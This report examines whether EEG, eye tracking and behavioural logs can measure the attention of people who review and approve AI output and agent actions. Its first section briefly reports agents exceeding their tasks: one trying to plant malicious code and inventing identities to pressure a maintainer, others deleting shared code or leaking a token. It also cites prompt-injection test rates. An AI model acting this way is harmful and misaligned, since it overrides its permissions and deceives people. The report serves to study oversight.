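# Should the attention of human AI overseers be measured physiologically?

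## How people who review AI output lose attention

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when necessary. These overseers, or reviewers, rate the answers that developers use to train models, try to provoke failures before a release, and approve the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers count this work as a safeguard, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The safeguard only works if reviewers pay attention, and an approval looks the same in the log whether or not anyone read the item.

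One response would be to measure attention. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp or ears, eye tracking records where a person looks, and software can log behaviour such as the time spent on each item. An employer could also plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. To judge these methods, it helps to know how attention fails and which missed faults have other causes.

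### What overseers do in an hour

A labeler rates, ranks or corrects AI outputs, or annotates data, for training. In a typical comparison task, the labeler sees a user's request, two answers from a model and a set of guidelines, picks the better answer and moves on to the next pair. Weak answers are common because the developer wants to identify them, but some faults are rare and hard to spot, such as an invented source in an otherwise sound paragraph. One wrong rating among many thousands does very little harm, but a habit of careless rating may do more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, describes a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever reads fluently, developers train on those approvals, and later models produce more output that is easy to skim and approve. The paper presents this loop as a risk and does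 not measure it.

A red-teamer tries to make a model fail so that the developer can fix the failure. Red-teamers spend their time writing prompts or building scenarios, reading the results and deciding which count as failures. Most attempts don't succeed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in the material that coding agents read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in their guarded mode, while 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its least restricted mode. If the red-teamer overlooks a failure, it reaches everyone who uses the product.

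Testers also meet failures they did not set out to provoke. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In the maintainer's case, that vigilance came from outside AISI. AISI's staff were not watching the runs live, and they learned of the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, from a general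 security alert about unusual data transfers.

An agent supervisor watches, approves or stops the actions of an AI agent. Most of what researchers know about this job comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the authors' company. These developers set limits and agreed a plan with the agent beforehand, rarely watched it work, and then read through the changed files. Depending on the settings, the tool may pause many times an hour until the developer approves a command.

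Few of those commands could do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed 0.8% of about a million sampled agent actions as apparently irreversible, and an irreversible action, such as sending an email, is usually what the user wanted. Unwanted actions can be serious, though. Anthropic's internal incident log, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, includes deleted branches of shared code, an engineer's access token uploaded to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

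### The vigilance decrement

Approving a long run of harmless AI actions while waiting for a harmful one resembles watching a radar screen, a job that psychologists began to study during the Second World War. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He studied vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long period.

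Mackworth built a laboratory version of the radar watch and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved around a clock face in small jumps, about one per second. At irregular intervals it made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a button. Each half-hour had about twelve double jumps, or roughly one in 150 movements, and a session usually lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10% within the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. This decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance, as did amphetamines for a while. Researchers still use the test. The sleep-deprivation experiment in *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance* placed twelve signals in a 30-minute session.

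Similar declines occur at work. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of occupational research that found performance dropping within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. They argue that watching a reliable automated system for rare failures may be the task least suited to human attention. They also accept that laboratory results do not always apply to real jobs, where experienced operators can partly compensate.

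That caution applies fairly strongly to AI review. Mackworth's watchers could not slow the clock down or look at a jump twice, whereas a labeler or a developer reading code can usually slow down and reread, and the meaning of the material may hold their interest. The clock test more closely resembles the work of an agent supervisor facing a stream of near-identical permission prompts than that of a red-teamer, who invents something new every few minutes.

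### Why detection falls

Psychologists disagree about why attention declines. Resource theory, which goes back to Daniel Kahneman's work in 1973, treats attention as a limited capacity that continuous use depletes, so watching is hard work even when nothing happens. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) point out that this theory does not easily explain why performance starts to fall so soon, or why a brief break or a change of task restores it quickly.

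The main rival explanation is underload. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that a monotonous task makes responding automatic, so the mind drifts away from it. This theory does not easily explain why attention also declines in complex and engaging tasks, which are less likely to become automatic. In 2015 Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the two accounts. They argued that a person needs continuous mental control to keep competing thoughts out, and that this control weakens over time even if the total supply of attention stays the same. Sharpe and Tyndall object that this still does not explain why lapses, short periods of inattention to the task, seem inevitable. Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the mind keeps comparing the current task with other things it could be doing, so attention will sometimes switch away even when the stakes are high.

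The disagreement matters for anyone organising review work, because a depleted reviewer needs less to do and an underloaded one may need more. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, argues that both problems can affect the same person on the same day. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight went with 12% more mental fatigue. The fatigue was self-reported, and the survey did not test whether tired workers missed more errors.

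Sharpe and Tyndall go further than any of these theories and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They note that the brain's sensitivity to visual input rises and falls several times a second, and that brain networks associated with rest and mind-wandering keep interacting with those that support the task. Brief episodes of sleep also become more common the longer people work on a task, even when they are otherwise awake. Elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people taking the stimulant modafinil are apparent counterexamples, but Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that these groups manage their attention better and still have the same basic limits.

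The evidence supports the claim that everyone's attention lapses, but it is less informative about how many faults reviewers miss as a result. A lapse of a fraction of a second should not stop a reviewer from checking an answer that stays on the screen for half a minute, but a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten minutes could approve dozens of answers in that time. The 2026 paper by Sharpe and colleagues is also more careful than its predecessor, and treats the existence of a hard limit on attention as an open empirical question.

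### Seeing less and approving more

A reviewer who starts missing more faults may have become worse at telling faulty work from sound work, or less willing to flag faults. A count of missed faults cannot separate these two changes, but signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, can. It uses the hit rate H, the share of real faults that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two measures, sensitivity and the criterion, are calculated from these values. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which applies both measures to language models acting as reviewers, explains sensitivity as how different faulty and sound work look to the overseer,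 and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them.

The figures below describe an imaginary reviewer at the start of a shift and in two possible states later on.

| Measure | Start of shift | Later: sees less | Later: readier to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, FA | 10% | 24% | 3% |
| Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(FA) | 2.12 | 0.95 | 2.12 |
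| Criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)] | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |

A reviewer who used to miss 20% of faults can come to miss 40% in two ways. The reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, in which case false alarms rise along with misses. Or the reviewer may still tell them apart as well as before but demand stronger evidence before objecting, in which case false alarms fall. Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two cases. Overall accuracy can also hide the difference, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out about people working with AI advice.

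Small samples can make z infinite, as when a reviewer catches all of five faults and H is 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the usual correction of adding one half to the hits and one to the number of faults. Five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Both kinds of change are plausible in a tired reviewer. Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* discusses experiments in which sensitivity (d′) fell while people watched a clock hand for brief pauses, so at least some of the decline in that task came from people getting worse at detecting the pauses. People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In a search task modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when fewer than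 1% did.

Leaning towards approval is not always a mistake. The same paper on AI-assisted work gives the threshold that produces the best results on average:

β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

β* is how many times more likely the evidence must be if an item is faulty than if it is sound before the reviewer should flag it. V_CR is the value of correctly passing a sound item, C_FA the cost of a false alarm, V_H the value of catching a fault and C_M the cost of a miss. If one item in a hundred is faulty, the first fraction is 99. The reviewer should then lean heavily towards approval unless catching a fault matters about 99 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, as it probably does for a command that might delete a live database.

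### Misses that have other causes

An attentive reviewer can still miss a fault for lack of knowledge or information. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that their understanding of code they had not written was "very surface level". The approval prompt may also leave out what the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reviewer cannot see from the prompt.

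Time pressure also makes reviewers miss errors. A reviewer may know what a proper check involves but skip it because a deadline is close. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide about permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it is poor evidence of growing trust.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. It can be a deliberate choice, at least at first. Some of the developers in the Microsoft interviews assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that the agent had done what its plan said. A person working this way may be wide awake and concentrating on something else. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the effect builds up, because people who rely on automation get less practice at the judgement they need when it fails.

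Reviewers who defer to the AI, unlike complacent ones, do look at the item and may have doubts, but they accept the system's answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this as a response bias, a general tendency to accept advice whatever its quality. This tendency improves results when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and can worsen them when the AI is less accurate. It harms oversight most when the reviewer was right to doubt the answer.

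### Approval fatigue among agent users

Approval fatigue occurs when people have had to approve so much that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best current figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before many actions. In an early post about an automated alternative to these prompts, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of them. By August 2026, its figure was 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

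A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless. But two other findings make reflexive clicking a more likely explanation. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently object when a question engages them, although they may reject some plans as a matter of taste, which rarely matters for a single command. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only about one in seven planted dangerous commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

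Anthropic's earlier data allow a more favourable reading. People new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic took this as a sign that they were actively monitoring the agent, intervening when something looked wrong instead of checking each step. That may be true of many of them, but the data don't show how often they should have intervened.

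If fatigue grows with the number of approvals, asking for more of them could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of actions let 42% through, because the reviewer stayed reliable for longer. The absolute numbers depend on a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, which Turan labelled himself.

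Turan's result follows from the curve he put in. He acknowledges that he assumed the shape of the decline and did not fit it to data from people, and he lists a study of real reviewers as the next step.

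## What a measure of attention would have to prove

Sensors don't record a reviewer's reliability, so their data can't directly replace the assumption Turan had to make about how it declines. To learn anything about oversight from a brain recording or an eye tracker, an employer has to infer the reviewer's mental state from the reading, the chance of catching a fault from that mental state, and the quality of the oversight from that chance.

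Makers of medical wearables face a similar problem. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) divides the evidence for such a device into three stages. Verification tests the sensor alone against a known reference, for example by shaking a motion sensor at a known rate. Analytical validation tests on people whether the software turns the signal into the right physical quantity, such as heart rate. Clinical validation tests whether that quantity identifies the condition of interest in a defined group of people and a defined setting. The paper treats clinical utility, or whether using the device improves anyone's health, as a further question.

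An EEG headband for reviewers would have to pass the same series of tests. It would have to record voltages correctly, and its software would have to extract a brain rhythm from them despite interference from blinks and jaw movements. The rhythm would have to distinguish lapses from attention in people reviewing AI output. Finally, teams using the headband would have to let fewer harmful faults through than teams without it. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the next, because a headband could perfectly measure a rhythm that has little to do with lapses, or detect every lapse when lapses cause few of the missed faults.

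In *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, a 2020 report from the US Army Research Laboratory, Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues warn that a physiological response does not prove the mental state that usually goes with it. One state can produce several responses, and several states can produce the same response. Theta activity, brain waves of about 4 to 8 cycles per second, increases with both drowsiness and demands on working memory. A rise in theta could therefore mean that a reviewer is dozing off or that they are keeping track of a complicated program. Neubauer and colleagues recommend combining several signals to narrow down the possibilities, but researchers would still have to check the combination against known lapses of attention.

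### What counts as a lapse

To check a detector, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of when people were actually inattentive. No instrument provides one, and even a "gold standard", as Goldsack and colleagues point out, is only the best measure a field has agreed on. Research on drowsy drivers shows the main options for ground truth.

The simplest way to judge drowsiness is to ask the person. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, drivers rate themselves from 1 (fully alert) to 9 (very sleepy). *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* found that drivers often misjudged their own drowsiness, so the study averaged each driver's rating with those of two trained observers every ten minutes. It counted averages of 7 or more as drowsy and 5 or less as alert. This leaves out the moments in between, which are probably the hardest to classify and which a device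 in daily use could not skip. A rating every ten minutes will also miss a lapse of a few seconds.

Other studies rely on observers alone. In *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, five evaluators scored videos of drivers' faces. In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving* (Anund, Fors and colleagues, 2013), observers sat in the back seat on a motorway and rated the sleepiness of 24 drivers. Observers can see drooping eyelids and swerving, but they would have more trouble noticing that a reviewer who is looking at the screen is thinking about something else.

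Reaction time gives a more objective label. In one of the two datasets used in *DeltaGateNet* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car drifts out of its lane at unpredictable moments, and the driver counts as drowsy if the steering correction comes unusually late. The same label is hard to collect in AI review, where few events demand an instant response. The other dataset labels drivers by how far their eyelids were closed. Good performance on it shows that brain signals can predict eyelid closure, which a camera can measure without EEG.

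Missed targets come closest to what an employer wants to know, but misses can also rise because reviewers have become more willing to approve. The false-alarm rate doesn't always distinguish this from lapsed attention because, as *Beyond detection rate* points out, false alarms in classic vigilance tasks are often so rare at the start that they have no room to fall. Attentive reviewers also miss faults they don't understand, so a detector trained on missed faults might learn to recognise difficult material instead of lapses.

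These options can give different results for the same people. Welhaf, Meier and Kane (2025), in *Building a construct-valid battery of performance and self-report indicators of sustained attention*, gave 402 students a set of attention tasks and interrupted some of them to ask what the students had been thinking about. Students who performed less consistently also tended to report more mind-wandering, but the correlation was only 0.29, so each measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. This compares people with one another and doesn't show how well the measures agree from moment to moment. Still, a detector built on performance would probably pick out a rather different set of inattentive people than one built on self-report. Welhaf and colleagues recommend using what the two measures have in common.

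### Testing on people the model has not seen

Most modern detectors are machine-learning models, which researchers train on some recordings and test on others. In EEG research, many teams cut each person's recording into short segments and randomly assign the segments to training or testing. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) warns that this puts the same people in both sets. A model can then score well by recognising a person's brain patterns and assigning the label that person usually had in training. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) adds that segments recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal, so random splitting inflates results even for a single person. The standard way to test whether a model works on new people is to train it on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat for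 each person.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the data are split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) simulates EEG-like data from 30 people, with 20 segments each. When segments were split randomly between training and testing, accuracy was 97.0%. When the model was tested on people it had never seen, accuracy fell to 71.0%, ranging from 50% (no better than chance) to 95% depending on the person.

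Real recordings show the same pattern. Yip and colleagues' model told alert from drowsy drivers with 96.8% accuracy when it had trained on other segments from the same drivers, and with 83.2% accuracy on new drivers. When the model had to choose among three levels of fatigue, its accuracy was 81.9% on drivers it had trained on and 55.6% on new ones. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

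An employer could get closer to the higher figures by calibrating the model to each reviewer. That would require labelled examples of the reviewer's own lapses and a test on later days to check that the calibration still works. It would also require examples from review work, since a model that detects sleepiness in drivers may not detect when a wide-awake reviewer has started to skim.

### Attention among the other conditions for oversight

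A detector that passed these tests would still cover only part of what a reviewer needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To achieve this, overseers have to monitor the AI system and intervene when necessary.

In the framework, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and that a suitable action be feasible at that moment. Attention is one of several influences on detection, along with motivation, training and interface design. If a prompt hides a command's effects, the relevant information is unavailable to the agent's supervisor, however attentive they are. A supervisor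 who spots a problem may still let it pass if they lack the authority to stop the agent.

An earlier account gives attention a more basic role. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only with power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. They treat attention as part of self-control. They say that oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles becomes ineffective if the task is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Both accounts treat attention as necessary but not sufficient for oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which lists conditions for reviewing software written by AI, also includes vigilance, but the indicators it suggests are the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches over time and how often the reviewer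 overrules the machine.

An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the other conditions matter. In it, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Beginners caught 17% of these defects and advanced programmers 57%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. The share caught also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. Lapses in attention alone are unlikely to explain such differences, because the researchers varied which tasks people did first.

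### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the inferences combine. A reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. The reviewer catches 70% of faults when attentive and 30% during a lapse, and 10% of the outputs fall in lapses. On average, 18 of the faults arrive while the reviewer is attentive and 2 during lapses. The reviewer misses 5.4 of the 18 and 1.4 of the 2, or 6.8 in all. With no lapses, the reviewer would still miss 6.0.

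Suppose a sensor flags 80% of the outputs reviewed in a lapse (its sensitivity, a different quantity from d′) and correctly leaves 90% of the others alone (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 outputs are reviewed in a lapse, it flags 170 outputs, 80 of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 89%, slightly lower than the 90% a device would score by always reporting "attentive". *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* advises against reporting accuracy alone when one category is much more common than the other.

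The employer now sends the 170 flagged outputs to a second reviewer, who works independently and also catches 70% of faults. The flagged outputs contain about 1.66 faults that the original reviewer missed, and the second reviewer catches about 1.16 of them. Rechecking 170 outputs picked at random would catch 0.81. The table compares these results with those for a reviewer whose attention lapses on 40% of outputs.

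| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% in lapses | 40% in lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Faults missed if lapses never happened | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Outputs flagged (rightly) | 170 (80) | 380 (320) |
| Faults saved by rechecking flagged outputs | 1.16 | 3.39 |
| Faults saved by rechecking as many at random | 0.81 | 2.45 |
| Gain from the sensor | 0.35 | 0.94 |

A formula gives the last row directly:

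gain = N × f × r × (m_L − m_A) × p(1 − p) × (Se + Sp − 1)

N is the number of outputs, f is the share that are faulty, r is the second reviewer's hit rate, and p is the share of outputs reviewed during lapses in attention. m_L and m_A are the miss rates during a lapse and at full attention, and Se and Sp are the sensor's sensitivity and specificity. The sensor's quality affects only the final bracket, which is 0.7 here. A perfect sensor would raise it to 1, but the gain would rise from 0.35 to only 0.50 faults per 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer's miss rate were the same at full attention as during a lapse, the gain would be zero with any sensor.

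The sensor's value therefore depends on how many misses come from lapses, and the sensor cannot measure that number. The calculation may slightly understate the sensor's value, though, because faults that an attentive reviewer misses are often hard to spot. A second reviewer is likely to miss those too, but may catch a fault that was missed during a lapse. In the extreme case where the second reviewer catches none of the hard faults, rechecking the flagged outputs catches 0.78 faults and rechecking at random catches 0.17.

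### Four uses and their standards of proof

Goldsack and colleagues note that American regulators judge a device by what its maker claims for it, so the same hardware can fall under different rules. The evidence needed for an attention sensor likewise depends on how the employer uses the result.

A private alert, which only the reviewer sees, needs the least evidence. A false alarm interrupts the reviewer only briefly, and they can ignore it. The sensor only has to detect when this person departs from their usual state, so it is enough to calibrate it to one individual. Neubauer and colleagues think such a sensor has an advantage over performance measures, which reveal a problem only once performance has dropped. But the maker should still show that reviewers do better with the alerts than without them. At the 10% lapse rate, more than half of the alerts would be false, and people may well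 switch them off. At a 40% lapse rate, 84% of the alerts would be correct.

An employer might instead use the sensor to trigger a break or a second review. Individual flags can then be wrong, as long as the flagged outputs contain more missed faults than the same number chosen at random. The sensor should also do better than simpler rules, such as a break every half hour or a second review of whatever could do the most damage. These comparisons require data on faults, which a study doesn't provide if it only shows that the sensor agrees with a sleepiness scale.

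A certificate that a review was attentive is a much stronger claim, because an auditor or customer will probably take it as evidence that the review was good. In the example with 10% of outputs in lapses, the sensor leaves 830 of the 1,000 outputs unflagged, and the reviewer catches 69% of the faults in those, compared with 66% overall. The certificate would nearly always be right about attention but would be almost no evidence of quality. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, contrast checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting. An attention log would fit easily into a checklist, but the issuer would need an empirical test to justify the certificate, and Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that such tests take considerable expertise.

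Pay and discipline require proof about a particular person. In the example, a reviewer who never lapsed would still get about 100 flags per 1,000 outputs, compared with 170 for the reviewer who lapsed a tenth of the time. With enough data, an employer could tell the two apart if the sensor were equally accurate for everyone. The simulated EEG results suggest that it may not be, since accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% depending on the person. Someone whose signals the model reads badly could look inattentive every day, and more recording would not correct the error. Before cutting anyone's pay, the employer would need to know the sensor's error rate for that person on that kind of work, and to rule out other causes of the signal, such as illness or medication.

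## Measuring attention from brain activity

EEG is an obvious candidate for measuring attention because it records brain activity directly. The electrodes detect only voltages, so software has to turn those into an attention score. Most methods come from studies of pilots, drivers and people watching for simple signals, whose work differs a lot from reading an AI's answer or checking its code.

### From electrodes to a score

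When many neurons near the surface of the brain are active together, electrodes on the scalp can pick up their combined voltage, usually a few tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). Medical and research caps can have up to 256 electrodes, with conductive gel to improve contact with the skin. Dry electrodes need no gel and take less time to set up. But they often give a noisier signal, according to *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), a review by researchers at aerospace institutes in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

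Software then has to remove artefacts, the parts of the recording that don't come from the brain. Blinks produce much larger voltages than brain activity, and the muscles of the jaw and neck add fast activity that overlaps with brain rhythms. Filtering out very slow and very fast changes removes only some of this. Independent component analysis, a common next step, splits the recording into sources that each have a fixed pattern across the electrodes, so that an analyst or a program can delete the ones that look like blinks or muscles. It can't separate more sources than there are electrodes, so it is of little use for earbuds with two. Artefact subspace reconstruction estimates what is normal for a person from a clean stretch of recording, then replaces bursts that deviate strongly from it. According to the cockpit review, this has worked with dry electrodes in real flight, but running such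 methods live is still difficult.

Blink and muscle artefacts in EEG tend to increase as people tire. A model trained on poorly cleaned recordings may therefore be detecting more frequent blinking, which a camera could detect without electrodes.

The software next cuts the recording into windows, often a second or more long, and calculates the power of each rhythm, which is the squared size of its waves added up over a band of frequencies. The most common bands in attention research are theta (about 4 to 8 waves per second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30). Short windows give rough estimates, since one second contains only a few theta waves, but long windows can blur a brief lapse. A classifier then combines the band powers, often with other features such as the shape of the waves, into a probability that the person is in a certain state, which the product displays as a score.

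### The engagement index

The simplest scores need no trained classifier. In the 1990s Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA compared several ratios of band power as signs of whether a person was still engaged in a partly automated task. They settled on this one:

engagement index = β / (α + θ)

Each Greek letter stands for the power in that band. Beta tends to be stronger in people who are alert and busy, alpha in people who are relaxed and theta in people who are drowsy, so the ratio should fall as engagement does. NASA's experimental system used the index to decide when to hand a task back to the person.

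The invented figures below, in square microvolts, show how the index could behave for a reviewer.

| State of the reviewer | θ | α | β | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Mind wandering, alpha doubles | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Following a complicated program, theta rises | 18 | 8 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Mind wandering with a clenched jaw, beta rises too | 10 | 16 | 15 | 0.58 |

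The index falls as much when the reviewer concentrates harder as when they drift off, because of the ambiguity in theta that Neubauer and colleagues warned about. The clenched jaw gives the highest score because muscle activity reaches into the beta band. In a real recording, several bands would change at once, and the result would depend on electrode placement.

Some recent evidence does support the index. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded EEG from 29 people as they handled several tasks at once in a simulator. The researchers occasionally froze the simulation and asked participants what was going on, a standard test of situation awareness. An engagement index recorded over the back of the head predicted the answers, even after accounting for workload, task difficulty and performance. Situation awareness is closer than sleepiness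 to what an employer wants to know about a reviewer, because someone who can't say what is happening is in a poor position to intervene.

People in that study scored about half as well on situation awareness when they only monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves. A model using EEG could tell the two conditions apart with 76% accuracy, though it's unclear from the abstract whether it was tested on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Even perfect accuracy would only show whether someone was monitoring or doing the tasks. An employer already knows that an agent supervisor is monitoring, and wants to know whether they are doing it attentively.

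The same study also used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Those readings did not correlate with situation awareness, although one of them predicted task performance.

Commercial products don't necessarily treat the bands the way NASA did. *Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?*, a 2022 report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, includes a chart for earbuds sold by Emotiv, a Californian company. The chart links high attention and low stress to more theta and alpha waves, and low attention and high stress to more beta waves and even faster gamma waves. The attentive worker in Emotiv's chart would look disengaged on the NASA index. Emotiv combines attention with stress in this chart and feeds many other analyses into its scores, so its algorithm could still work. But a buyer can't assume that two products with an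 "attention" score measure the same thing.

### Brain activity before a missed target

An index averaged over minutes can show that someone is tiring, but catching a lapse requires a signal that changes within seconds. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* describes several experiments that found such a signal. In 2009 O'Connell and colleagues asked people to watch images and spot the few that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the others. Up to 20 seconds before an error, alpha power began to rise over part of the right side of the brain. In 2014 Martel and colleagues found a similar rise about 10 seconds before people missed a target on Mackworth's clock test.

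Ten seconds' warning would be enough to pause a queue of approval requests. But these patterns come from comparing many misses with many successes, and a difference that is clear on average may be too small to identify a single lapse. Alpha also rises and falls for other reasons. According to the review, the rise before a miss probably reflects a shift towards internally focused attention. On the clock test, that means the watcher has stopped watching. But a reviewer who looks away from the code to work out whether a function can fail is also focusing internally, and this may be the most useful part of the job.

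Another signal is the P300 (or P3), a positive swing in voltage that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a person recognises a rare event they were looking for. It is hard to see in a single recording because other brain activity is as large or larger. Researchers therefore average many responses, which divides the unrelated activity by the square root of the number of responses. If the P300 measures 10 microvolts and the background 20, averaging 25 responses reduces the background to 4 microvolts. In Martel and colleagues' experiment, the P300 was already smaller for events up to five seconds before a miss, which suggests that people disengaged gradually.

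To find a P300, the software needs the time of the event that triggered it. Each jump of the pointer in the clock test happens at a known time, as does the appearance of a permission prompt, but a page of text provides no such event. An eye tracker could record when the reader reached each line, but the reader may only realise a line is wrong several lines later, when something else contradicts it.

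A third method makes part of the screen flicker, so it doesn't need timed events. The brain's visual areas respond at the same frequency as the flicker, more strongly when the person attends to it. Ladouce and colleagues (2025) used a dim flicker of 14 flashes per second during a 45-minute clock test and found that the response weakened before lapses. Unlike alpha and theta, the response did not drift as the session went on. The flicker can be barely visible, so a version for text or code seems possible. But it would measure visual attention to the screen, so the response might also weaken when a reviewer stops reading to think.

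### What recent classifiers can tell apart

Some of the highest accuracies outside the laboratory come from a study aboard an aircraft. In *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025), nine commercial pilots did tasks on a tablet while someone else flew the plane. The tasks were to track a convoy's position from radio messages, classify targets on the ground and acknowledge warnings within five seconds. The tablet logged every error. McGuire and Moshfeghi then trained models to distinguish one-second windows with an error from those without, using data from a 24-channel gel EEG cap, eye-tracking glasses and a chest-strap heart monitor.

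| Signal | Pilots | Accuracy on the ground | Accuracy in flight | In flight, on a pilot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 9 | 89.2% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Eye tracking | 4 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% |

The heart signals gave an accuracy of about 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that the physical demands of flying masked any mental effect. EEG accuracy fell only slightly, even in spiral dives at twice normal gravity. This is good evidence that an EEG cap can keep working in a noisy, moving environment, and an office should be much easier.

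The drop for new pilots is surprisingly small compared with the 13 points that Yip and colleagues' drowsiness model lost on new drivers. This may be partly because the researchers also describe keeping pilots apart when dividing the data for the test behind the main figures. When they trained a separate model for each pilot, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%.

The model detected errors after they had happened. Brains produce a characteristic response within about half a second of a mistake, and the one-second windows were meant to capture it. Some of the information may also have come from the eyes, since EEG electrodes pick up eye movements and the cleaning steps that McGuire and Moshfeghi list include no separate removal of blinks. Either way, the result doesn't show that EEG can detect inattention before it causes an error, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

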